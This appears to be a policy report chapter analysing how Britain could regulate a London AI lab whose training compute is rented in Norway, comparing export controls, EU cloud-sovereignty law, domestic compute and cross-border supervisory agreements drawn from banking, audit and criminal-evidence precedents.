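The AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States rescinded before enforcing it, contained a control of this kind. It would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for close allies. It would also have applied to some models trained abroad on advanced American chips. Under such a rule, Britain and the United States could both demand a licence for the London lab's model, and British approval would not override an American refusal. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that the US government is willing to apply export law to models even without a rule written for them.

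Regulators learn from export controls who will receive a model and how they intend to use it, but little about whether it is safe. The controls also become useless once a lab publishes the model's weights. Know-how is even harder to contain because researchers carry it in their heads, and British law, unlike American law, generally does not restrict what they tell foreign colleagues inside the country.

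Requiring licences to rent foreign computing power carries a high risk of driving labs away if the licences take months. A lab that needed permission for every rental might move its research staff to the country with the chips, and Britain would then lose the lab as well as the compute. Controls on selling trained model weights to a few hostile countries would burden a lab far less.

### Nexperia and the limits of emergency powers

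The Dutch government tried the most forceful tool in September 2025. Nexperia, the company Britain had ordered out of Newport, is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple chips in huge numbers, many for cars. The economy minister, Vincent Karremans, feared that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe, so he invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used in this way before. For up to a year, he could block or reverse company decisions that might harm production or European supply.

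A week later, in a separate case, a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in the company under independent management. Both measures worked within Dutch territory. But about 70 per cent of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, and the Chinese government banned their export. Nexperia's Chinese unit stopped following orders from Nijmegen, and carmakers ran short of parts. On 19 November the minister suspended his order after talks with Beijing, but the court's measures stayed in place.

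The Dutch government had full legal authority over the headquarters but still had to retreat, because another government controlled a stage of production the company needed. The London lab depends on its rented machines in the same way. If British ministers took over its management, they would gain its records, code and passwords. But they could use its chips only as long as Norway allowed it and the American operator kept supplying them. Norway is much friendlier than China, though, and an ally would have less reason to retaliate.

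Stopping a run is easier than keeping one going. The lab's engineers control the job over a network, so if Britain ordered them to stop it, they could do so within minutes, without any inspector in Norway. Britain could then use the operator's figures to confirm that the chips had gone idle. Relying on foreign compute therefore weakens this power less than most others, provided the lab obeys.

Britain has no such power over AI, but Parliament has shown that it can create such powers quickly. On 12 April 2025 it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day so that the government could give orders to British Steel, whose Chinese owner was about to let its blast furnaces go cold. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) later listed a bill to nationalise steel companies.

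A lab could copy a model abroad while legislators were still debating an emergency law, whereas a steelmaker could not move a blast furnace in that time. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer in less than half an hour. A country would therefore have to pass any emergency power over labs before an emergency began. The law should also define narrowly when the power applies, limit how long it lasts and allow a quick appeal to a court. Otherwise, investors may fear that a minister could take over any lab whose politics or owners he disliked.

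### Whether labs would leave

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, treats rules for technology companies as a game in which the government acts first. The company then complies, leaves the market, or moves the regulated work abroad while hoping to serve the same customers. If the company moves the work, the government can accept the loss or extend its law to conduct abroad. Google, for example, scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law was more lenient, and offered the service in Europe too.

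Research finds that companies don't often move to avoid a rule, partly because they expect governments to extend their laws to cover companies that leave. Large governments can do this more easily, and Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's. Another country can also attract companies with light rules and share in the profits. According to the same research, Ireland has done this within the EU.

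Companies with large physical assets in a country find it hardest to leave. A lab that owned a data centre in Wales would have billions of pounds' worth of equipment under British authority. The London lab has only offices and staff in Britain, and it could log in to its Norwegian machines just as well from Toronto. Foreign compute doesn't change the home government's legal power over the lab, but it indirectly weakens the government by letting the lab threaten to leave more credibly.

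Staff are harder to move abroad than files, however. Researchers have families and mortgages, and many would rather change employer than country. A lab would probably put up with filing a notice that took its lawyers a week, but it might leave to avoid a licence that delayed each large training run by three months while its rivals went ahead.

Britain could also make the departure itself subject to review. The National Security and Investment Act covers transfers of valuable information and techniques, so ministers could call in a plan to move the lab's code and weights to a new Canadian company. They could block the transfer if they found a risk to national security, but they could not stop the researchers from resigning and joining the new company.

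## Would domestic compute restore authority?

Under a training licence or an access clause, the London lab's chips stay in Norway with an American operator. A more ambitious remedy is to move the compute to Britain. The argument for this is that a government can be sure of overseeing a lab only if the machines are on its own soil and the company running them takes no orders from abroad.

Suppose the lab moved its training to a data centre in Wales run by a British company with no foreign parent. Britain would then be the home state, the host state and the operator's state. With a suitable statute, its inspectors could enter the building, demand the operator's records and make the operator stop the training run. No other government could easily forbid the operator to cooperate or order it to stop serving the lab.

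The argument depends on the compute being both located in Britain and run by a British operator, because an American operator in Wales would still answer to the US government, and a British operator in Norway could not let British inspectors in without Norway's consent.

Running Fable 5, a leading American model, on a French company's servers would not have kept it available in June 2026, because the American order covered finished models. Supporters of domestic compute still cite the episode. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* notes that the model went offline nine days after the European Commission proposed its new cloud law, and treats this as a demonstration of Europe's dependence.

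Domestic compute also cannot make up for a missing law. Britain has no statute for frontier AI, so a regulator who could enter the Welsh data centre would still have no such law to enforce there. The United States has jurisdiction over most of the leading labs, their operators and their data centres, yet it dropped its plan to make labs report large training runs.

### The Commission's diagnosis

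The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, is the most detailed attempt by an allied authority to reduce dependence on foreign compute. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-European companies hold more than 70 per cent of the market. The Commission fears that foreign laws could force them to hand over Europeans' data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their services. It mentions embargoes and sanctions as ways to put pressure on Europe.

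The Commission doesn't think location alone solves the problem. It writes that keeping data in Europe has met only some of the public sector's needs. It also dismisses the "sovereign" services that cloud companies offer, because those companies can still be subject to foreign laws. Richardson and colleagues came to a similar conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", each of which includes the requirements of the levels below it. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the main requirements.

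| Level | Main requirements | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU | Yes, if it guarantees that it need not report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government | The company itself |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU, a cybersecurity certificate, audits of foreign software | Yes, with safeguards against foreign access to data, interruptions and foreign sanctions | An independent auditor |
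| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU | Only if it comes from a country the Commission has approved | An independent auditor |
| 4 | A higher security certificate and effective control over all software | No | An independent auditor |

A national authority then decides whether to recognise the service, and other member states can object.

Levels 1 and 2 mostly secure the location of the service, and levels 3 and 4 add ownership. Ownership would matter in a serious dispute. An American operator at level 2 would have taken legal and technical measures to keep US orders from affecting its European customers. If Washington issued an order affecting them anyway, and the company could still carry it out despite those measures, the company would have to break either American law or its commitments in Europe. At level 3, there would be no American parent to receive the order.

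### Which companies count as foreign

The proposal takes its definition of control from the EU's defence fund, where control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through others. That test is harder to meet than the material influence test in British merger law. An American cloud company could perhaps hold a minority stake in a French operator, and have some say in its policy, without the operator losing level 3.

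The Commission could let companies from another country compete for level 3 if that country met all six conditions:

- The EU has formally found its protection of personal data adequate.
- It has no powers over the operator that conflict with EU rules on access to other data.
- It can't compel the operator to degrade or interrupt a service, or to apply sanctions that have no basis in European law.
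- It does not impede the operator's supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its own cloud market open to European companies.
- It gives European cloud services equal access to its public contracts.

The United States would very probably fail to meet the conditions. The CLOUD Act lets its prosecutors demand data held in Europe, and the June order showed that it can interrupt a service within hours. Its export controls also restrict the supply of advanced technology. The EU considers Britain's data protection adequate, but British sanctions bind British companies even where the EU has no matching measure. A strict reading of the third condition could exclude many close allies. Norway may be in a better position, because the Commission has marked the proposal as relevant to the European Economic Area, through which Norway adopts much EU law.

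### Who would have to use these services

The duties fall on public bodies that buy cloud services. Each member state would decide which public activities help preserve public order, for example in defence, policing, energy or health, and whether they need level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would need level 1. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that assessing these activities would remain a national responsibility. The Commission could still set a different level if it found a country's choice inadequate. A public body that had to change its supplier would get at most 12 months to do so.

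The exceptions are broad. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The Commission also expects that most public services won't need the highest levels.

Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European suppliers grow. They object that the Commission describes dependence as a matter of sovereignty but treats it as an information security risk. The law's exceptions give their prediction some support, because in a market where three foreign companies have 70 per cent of sales, many public bodies will be able to argue that they have no reasonable alternative.

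Private companies in critical sectors such as energy, banking and transport could carry out similar assessments voluntarily. The Commission could later make them compulsory and specify how companies must address the risks. Parliament or the Council could block such a measure within two months. Eurosmart (2026), an association of digital security companies, wants the law itself to require assessments and level 3 or 4 services in these sectors.

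### The proposal in Parliament and Council

The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Parliament and the Council of member state governments decide on an equal footing, according to the European Parliament's summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*.

Parliament seems to share the aim of reducing dependence. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), members want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete. But Cattan's *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (2026) describes a parliamentary report that challenges the Commission's "AI first" approach. The Council asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services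 in December 2025, but it does not appear to have agreed a position on the law.

Foreign suppliers are the main opponents. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of the CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. The Commission argues in its defence that world trade rules on public purchasing allow exceptions to protect public order, which may explain why it tied levels 2 to 4 to public order. The Commission would need a different justification for telling a private lab where to rent its chips.

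Most of the law would not apply until a year after it entered into force. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed early in 2027, public bodies would have no duties under it before 2028.

### What would change for a private lab

The proposal does not restrict where private labs train. A Paris lab could keep training in Virginia, and the London lab in Norway.

A lab that sold its AI to a European ministry would have to follow the rules, because the Commission counts access to a remotely hosted AI system as a cloud service. The service would need to meet at least level 1, which requires servers in the EU. But the Commission explicitly excludes the AI system and its underlying model from the definition, so the lab could train the model in Virginia and copy the weights to a data centre in Frankfurt for the ministry to use.

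The power to impose duties on critical sectors might extend a little further. EU cybersecurity law counts cloud providers among those sectors, so a lab that sells hosted AI could perhaps fall under it. The Commission might then require the lab to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. But this reading is strained, and the Commission would first have to show that specific circumstances justified the measure.

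The law might attract labs to Europe by making data centres easier to build. Each member state where companies are building data centres would designate at least one "acceleration zone", where permitting could take no more than 12 months. The aim is to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. But the rules do not depend on who owns the data centre, so Microsoft could use the zones as readily as a French company. European inspectors would have more AI chips on their territory, but American companies would operate many of them.

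National authorities would also gain the power to search cloud companies' premises and copy their documents. They could use this power to check whether a company deserved its assurance level, but not to find out what a customer was training. The Commission says the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty", and the new proposal adds no safety duties for labs.

### Seven gigafactories and 15 per cent of the world's compute

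The EU also plans to pay for compute directly. Its largest projects are AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that public bodies and companies would finance together. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Later that month the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of global computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, as EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*.

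One gigafactory would be enough for a large training run. The Commission's original 2025 plan was for about 100,000 advanced chips in each gigafactory. If these were Nvidia B200s running at 40 per cent of maximum speed, a single site could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 32 hours, and ten times that in under two weeks.

The 15 per cent target is far more demanding. Seven such sites would have the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a tenth of the world total in January 2026. But if that total doubled every nine months, the rate Epoch AI finds for newly sold chips, it would be about 40 times larger by January 2030. Fifteen per cent would then equal 90 million H100s, six times the world total in January 2026. Even if growth slows and the gigafactories get better chips, they would still supply only a small part of the target.

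Private companies would have to build most of the rest, and those with the money and experience to do it quickly are mainly American. Europe could therefore reach 15 per cent and still depend on foreign operators. The target measures how much compute is in Europe, which is the easier of the two conditions to meet.

### Public compute in Britain and Canada

Britain's public programme is the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers, public bodies and smaller companies. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly as fast as H100s. A single training run using the whole machine could reach the EU's threshold in about 53 days. In July 2025 the government promised to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030.

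Canada's strategy of December 2024 set aside C$2 billion for compute: up to C$1 billion for public machines, up to C$700 million to encourage private data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for compute. The last fund can also subsidise compute abroad, at a lower rate. The government's first large award, of up to C$240 million, went to the Toronto lab Cohere for compute in a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. Canada thus paid to bring a lab's compute onto its territory, but the United States can still claim authority over the company that runs the data centre.

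Isambard-AI comes closer to what supporters of domestic compute want, since a British university runs it in Britain. But it is too small and too heavily shared to replace the clusters that leading labs rent. Because Canada's approach uses private suppliers, it can reach a larger scale sooner but secures less independence.

### Conditions on public compute

A government that owns the machines can set conditions without passing a law. It could require a lab to announce its training plans, keep logs and let officials test the model halfway through training. If the lab refused, the government could deny it access to the machines.

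The Commission's proposal makes little use of this opportunity. Under Articles 8 and 9, the EU and its member states would reserve compute for "frontier AI priority projects". The EU would at least match what member states contribute, as far as its supercomputers' capacity allowed. A project would have to do pioneering work on frontier AI and involve at least three member states, which would pool computing time for it. The criteria don't include a safety test or a duty to report on training. But the AI Act would still apply to any model released in Europe, and officials could add conditions to the access rules for the EU's supercomputers.

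Britain and Canada do not appear to make safety tests a standard condition of access either. Public funders usually ask whether a project is worthwhile, feasible and eligible, and want a report on the results. A regulator could learn from such a report what a lab had done, but probably too late to affect a training run.

Such conditions would also not affect the labs that matter most. A start-up that can't afford to rent 1,000 chips may accept a safety test in return for free access to them, but OpenAI doesn't need a European supercomputer. Gigafactories could change this if they offered enough compute to attract large labs, but then each host country would be tempted to relax its conditions to win their business.

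### Scarce chips and higher costs

Critics of domestic compute say that it would cost more, but higher electricity prices would add little to the cost of a training run. British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, while Norway has cheap hydropower. A cluster of 15,000 B200s uses about 360,000 kilowatt-hours a day for the chips alone. If Welsh electricity cost 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour than Norwegian electricity, the lab would pay an extra $36,000 a day. Renting the chips at $4 an hour each would cost $1.44 million a day, so the extra electricity would add 2.5 per cent, or perhaps 5 per cent with cooling and other equipment.

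Scarcity is the more serious problem. Labs can pay slightly higher prices, but the clusters they would need haven't been built. New data centres need grid connections, which can take years, and their owners compete for chips with American companies that order far more. A British rule that took effect before the data centres were ready would stop the largest training runs.

### American chips in European buildings

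A domestic operator would still depend on American chips, and the United States can attach conditions to their export. The European Commission's own purchasing shows how far Europe is from avoiding this dependence. In a recent tender for cloud services, the Commission scored bidders on a scale whose top level is "full sovereignty", according to its *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Cloud sovereignty in focus as EU firms face new procurement standards* (2026) reports that this level requires a European supply chain from chips to software. None of the providers the article names reached that level. StackIT, Scaleway and a group including OVHcloud were one level below it, and Proximus, working with S3NS, a French company that uses Google's cloud technology, was two levels below.

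Supporters can reply that a European operator is worth having even if it uses American chips, because it could keep running the chips it already had after a ban on new sales, and a regulator could still get its records. Full independence would require Europe to design and make its own advanced AI chips, which is unlikely by 2030.

### Labs that fall behind or leave

A rule that labs must train at home would affect allied countries unequally. American labs could comply with an American version without changing much, since the United States has most of the world's AI compute and the companies that run it. A British version would bind the London lab but leave its American competitors free to use the largest clusters. The lab might fall behind, or it might move its headquarters to avoid the rule, and Britain would then lose its strongest claim to authority over it.

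Exempting small training runs would not help much, because the runs a government most wants to watch are the hardest to fit into domestic data centres. A more realistic rule would let the lab train abroad but require it to store recent copies of its weights in Britain and maintain a contract with a second operator.

Checking a training run also takes much less compute than performing it. If researchers develop a reliable way to replay parts of a run, a British regulator could repeat a randomly chosen 1 per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run on Isambard-AI in about 13 hours. It would need nothing from Norway or the operator except the lab's files.

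## Agreements between governments to share oversight

Britain could move the London lab's compute home to avoid depending on Norway and the United States, or it could ask them for help. Norway can let British inspectors in or send its own, and the United States can tell the operator to cooperate.

Rival governments can seldom agree to share oversight, because a government that inspects a data centre may misuse what it finds. Heim and colleagues note that the weights of an advanced model have great commercial and strategic value. The Chinese and American governments can both make their companies hand over data, and in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Allies also spy on each other, but they have more to lose if they abuse an agreement.

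### Reports to the lab's own government

Under the reporting rule that the United States proposed in 2024, the London lab's operator might have had to report a large training run to Washington. Heim and colleagues expect close allies to object on privacy grounds, since the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. They suggest that the operator report instead to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would share some information with the United States in return.

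Britain would then learn how many chips its own lab was using without asking Washington. The lab would have less reason to worry about its trade secrets, because its plans would go first to a government that wants it to succeed. The arrangement might also lead allies to adopt similar rules, since only a country with a working scheme could expect to receive the reports.

But the United States never finished the reporting rule, and Britain has no AI regulator with legal powers to act on a report. Operators would also have to decide where a customer is based. Manus, the company China forced Meta to give up, would have counted as Singaporean by its address. If operators went by the ultimate parent company instead, as under the American rule on remote access, reports on Google DeepMind in London would go to the US government. The proposal also leaves out Norway's government, the only one that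 can enter the building.

Heim and colleagues would eventually like an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries follow those standards partly because they want access to American banks. An AI body could give its members access to advanced chips if they supervise compute properly. The November 2026 rule on remote access already uses chip licensing as a threat, though only to keep compute from Chinese companies. Access to chips would be a weaker incentive if China began to sell comparable ones.

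### Agreements about criminal evidence

Police who need data from a company abroad traditionally ask that country's government for help. A 2013 review for President Obama found that such requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The CLOUD Act allows agreements that let investigators request data directly from the company. Britain signed the first in 2019, and it took effect in October 2022. Australia's has been in force since January 2024. Both cover only serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

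The text of the British agreement, in the US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019), includes any "computer data stored or processed for a user", so the agreement could cover training logs and weights. As under the CLOUD Act, the location of the servers doesn't matter. If the London lab were under criminal investigation, Britain could order the American operator to produce the lab's files from Norway.

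Under the agreement, each government promises that its own law will not stop companies from obeying the other's orders. The law of the country issuing an order, not the agreement, requires the operator to comply. For orders under the agreement, the promise removes the usual American ban on giving customers' files to foreign governments.

An AI regulator would still find it hard to use:

- The order must concern a suspected crime and a specific account, so the regulator could not ask for a list of every large training run.
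- Britain may not target American citizens, residents or companies. The agreement is therefore no help with OpenAI or Anthropic, and it may not cover a London lab's account that an American engineer also uses.
- British police send their requests through a unit at the Home Office, according to The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies*. An AI regulator would presumably have to do the same.
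- Britain can't pass the data to a third country, such as Norway, without American consent.

Parliament could get around part of the first limit. The agreement lets each country decide which conduct is a serious crime, so a British law could punish lying to the regulator about a training run with up to three years in prison. Britain could then use the agreement to investigate a suspected lie. For less serious crimes, Britain can still ask an operator to preserve data for up to 180 days, or to disclose who a customer is, how it pays and when it used the service, which is close to what a regulator would want to know first. But the United States can bar Britain from using the agreement for a particular category of order, and might do so if Britain seemed to be using criminal law for routine supervision.

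Even close allies disagree about such powers. Britain ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, then narrowed the demand to British users after losing a dispute over it in 2025. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple has returned to a secret surveillance court to challenge the narrower version.

The EU has gone further among its own members. Since 18 August 2026, a judge in one member state has been able to order a cloud company's office or legal representative in another to produce evidence for a criminal case. EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, an official summary, explains that the order applies wherever the data are stored. The company has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and may be fined up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it does not. If the order seeks sensitive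 data, the authorities in the second country may also receive a copy and can refuse it on certain grounds, such as that the conduct is not a crime there.

A French judge investigating a Paris lab could send an order to an American operator's Irish office and get files stored in Norway, unless the operator showed that complying would conflict with another country's law. The London lab's regulator could not send such an order because Britain is outside the EU, and the EU's AI Office could not because its fines are not criminal penalties. On the day the rules took effect, the law firm Houthoff warned in *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) of significant gaps in implementation among member states.

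For AI, the deadlines are most worth copying. An eight-hour deadline would be fast enough to affect a nine-day training run, but a ten-day deadline might be too slow.

### Inspectors on another country's soil

Banking regulators have more experience of routine supervision across borders. They gained some of it from the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which was run largely from London but had its main companies in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Supervisors from several countries began meeting to discuss the bank in 1988, but none of them supervised all of it. When they closed it in 1991, they found enormous fraud.

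The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) divides the supervision of an international bank between its home country and the countries that host its foreign offices. The home supervisor sets up a "college", a standing group that includes the main host supervisors, to exchange information about the bank's risks. The home supervisor can also visit the bank's foreign offices after telling the host. A supervisor that receives confidential information may use it only for supervision, and should consult the supervisor who sent it before acting on it. Each country has to write the principles into its own law because they are not a treaty.

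A college for the London lab would bring together British, Norwegian, American and EU officials. Britain would explain what the lab said it was training, Norway could report what its inspectors had found at the site, and the EU could share what the lab had told the AI Office. This would help offices with few staff. According to guidance from the Bank for International Settlements, sharing information can save supervisors' resources and reduce the burden on banks.

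A bank's branch in Oslo is part of the bank and needs a Norwegian licence, whereas the lab only rents machines in the data centre there. The data centre is more like a company that a bank hires, whose records a supervisor should be able to see under the same principles.

The home supervisor can also restrict where a bank operates, and even make it close a foreign office, if it cannot supervise the bank properly there. It needs no foreign consent to do this. A British AI regulator with a similar power could forbid the lab to train in any country that refused to admit inspectors. The lab would then have its own reasons to press the host country for an agreement.

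The American audit regulator's experience with China shows that outside pressure can lead even a rival government to accept foreign inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China obstructed it for over a decade. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in the affected companies' shares after three years of obstruction. China signed an agreement in August 2022. Under it, according to the PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the inspectors alone choose which firms and audits to examine, and they can see complete audit papers, keep what they need and interview everyone involved.

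That December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access. It said this was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created", as quoted in Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. Hundreds of Chinese companies had been at risk of losing their American listings.

The agreement has lasted despite suspicion about China's compliance. In February, the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission promised to have the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) look into whether China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October, the PCAOB's chairman spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

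Friendly relations between governments help but are not essential if one controls something the other badly wants. The EU could in principle refuse to admit models trained in countries that keep its inspectors out. That threat would be more believable against a small host country than against the United States, where most leading models come from. Accounting firms have to keep audit papers for years, which makes them easier to inspect than a training run, so an agreement on AI would need its own rules on keeping records.

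### Data embassies

A host state can go further and let another country's law apply inside a data centre on its territory. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia, which runs much of its government online, keeps copies of essential databases in Luxembourg in case it is attacked or invaded. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter the premises, much as they would for an embassy.

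Saudi Arabia has proposed a similar arrangement for foreign companies. Its communications regulator opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The draft has three kinds of hub. Private hubs would serve foreign governments under agreements with Saudi Arabia. Extended hubs would let other companies run the site under shared oversight. In virtual hubs, an approved Saudi provider would host foreign customers' systems under the law of the customer's home country, as TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law* explains.

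The draft was still under review on 9 June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026). It would take effect 60 days after official publication.

If Norway made the London lab's hall a British data embassy, British inspectors could enter without asking permission. But Norway might have to give up its own right to inspect, and until Britain passed an AI statute, the hall could have less supervision than before. The United States would still have authority over the operator and the chips.

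Virtual hubs also carry the risk that a lab could set up a subsidiary in a country with no AI law and rent the host's chips through it, so that the subsidiary's home law applied. The host would have to find out who really owned the customer, and it may be reluctant to investigate. Saudi Arabia hopes its hub law will attract investment, and Computer Weekly reports that analysts also expected the law to help the country obtain restricted American chips. Estonia had no such conflict of interest, because it was both the customer and the government whose law applied.

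### AI agreements between allies so far

The best-known AI deals between allied governments have concerned investment, research and the security of chips. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, promising that their AI institutes would exchange staff and work together to measure what advanced models can do. The deal is not legally binding, and it gives neither country a right to inspect training runs or see the other's confidential records. Three months later the United States suspended it during a trade dispute. The United Arab Emirates, a close American partner though not a treaty ally, promised in May 2025 to keep American chips from being diverted. That promise gives Washington some assurance about who has the chips, but not about the safety of the models trained on them.

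The institutes have done more in practice. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British testers could study models trained abroad without visiting a data centre, but only because the labs let them. Ansari notes that Britain has no answer to how it would verify compliance if a lab stopped cooperating. A government doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, and in September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. But testing a finished model reveals little about the training run and comes too late to stop it.

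### Secrecy, investment and withdrawal

Officials also need legal permission to share what they learn. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and has no similar statute, so it depends on the terms labs set. American officials can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets without authority. Few other countries appear to have written rules for sharing AI companies' secrets abroad.

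Companies under merger review often sign waivers that let authorities in different countries discuss their confidential documents, because they want a quick and consistent decision. A training licence could require an AI lab to sign a similar waiver. The lab would probably accept one that named the receiving authorities and limited how they could use the information, but object to one that let them pass it to a trade ministry or an intelligence agency.

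Host countries may be less willing than labs to cooperate. Bank supervisors cooperate partly because most of them oversee both domestic banks operating abroad and foreign banks operating at home, so they need each other's help. Norway, by contrast, hosts data centres but has no leading lab training models in Britain. If it closed a data-centre hall for a day so that British inspectors could work, it might annoy a valuable customer for another country's benefit. Some countries may offer light supervision to attract business, as Heim and colleagues fear. To encourage Norway to cooperate, Britain could pay for the inspections and share its test results, since Norwegians will use these models too.

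Governments can also withdraw from these agreements. Britain's agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act lasts five years unless the two countries extend it, and either can end it with one month's notice. A month is enough time to finish several training runs but not to build a data centre. A country that relied entirely on such an agreement could therefore lose its oversight long before it had domestic computing power to replace the agreement.

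### An agreement for the London lab

Britain, Norway and the United States could combine the most useful parts of these models.

| Clause | What it would require | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover runs expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, counting the compute used in all three countries | EU AI Act |
| Reports | The operator tells the lab's home regulator who is renting, how many chips and for how long, then sends daily totals | Proposal by Heim and colleagues |
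| Permission to comply | Each country makes sure its law lets the operator send these reports | UK-US data agreement |
| Records | The operator keeps usage data and the lab keeps logs and saved copies of the model for two years | Audit rules |
| Inspection | British inspectors choose what to examine and enter with Norwegian officials at a day's notice | US-China audit agreement |
| Stopping a run | If the lab ignores a British order, Norway makes the operator pause the run within eight hours | EU emergency deadline for evidence |
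| Secrecy | Officials use the information only for safety and pass it on only with the sender's consent | Basel principles |
| Supply | The United States consults Britain before making the operator drop the lab, and allows time to copy the weights | None close |
| Withdrawal | A country gives a year's notice, and runs already under way stay covered | UK-US data agreement, with longer notice |

Suppose the lab starts a nine-day run on 15,000 B200s and has promised to stop on the fifth day for a safety test. It doesn't stop, and when Britain orders a pause, it falsely replies that it has complied. The operator's daily total shows that the chips are still busy. Britain asks Norway for help, and the run stops on the sixth or seventh day. Without the agreement, Britain could punish the lab later, but an ordinary request for legal assistance would probably still be pending when the run ended.

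All three countries would have to make changes. Britain would need a statute creating a regulator with the power to order a pause. Norway would need the power to enforce that order, and would probably insist on a right to refuse if the order broke Norwegian law. The United States would need to do the least to allow the basic reports, because American law already lets cloud companies give foreign governments records that don't reveal the contents of customers' files. Access to the contents would require the lab's consent or a new law.

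The supply clause would be the hardest to negotiate. After its order to Anthropic in June 2026, the US government is unlikely to give up the power to act immediately when it sees a threat to national security. It might agree to consult Britain in other cases, and to let a customer retrieve its files before losing access to the chips. American cloud companies would have reason to support these concessions, because foreign labs that fear a sudden cut-off may rent elsewhere.

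The lab could still avoid the agreement by moving its training to a country that had not signed. Britain could prevent this by licensing large training runs only in signatory countries, just as a bank's home supervisor can close foreign offices it can't supervise. Enough countries would have to sign to give the lab a real choice of data centres, or the rule would have much the same drawbacks as making the lab train at home.
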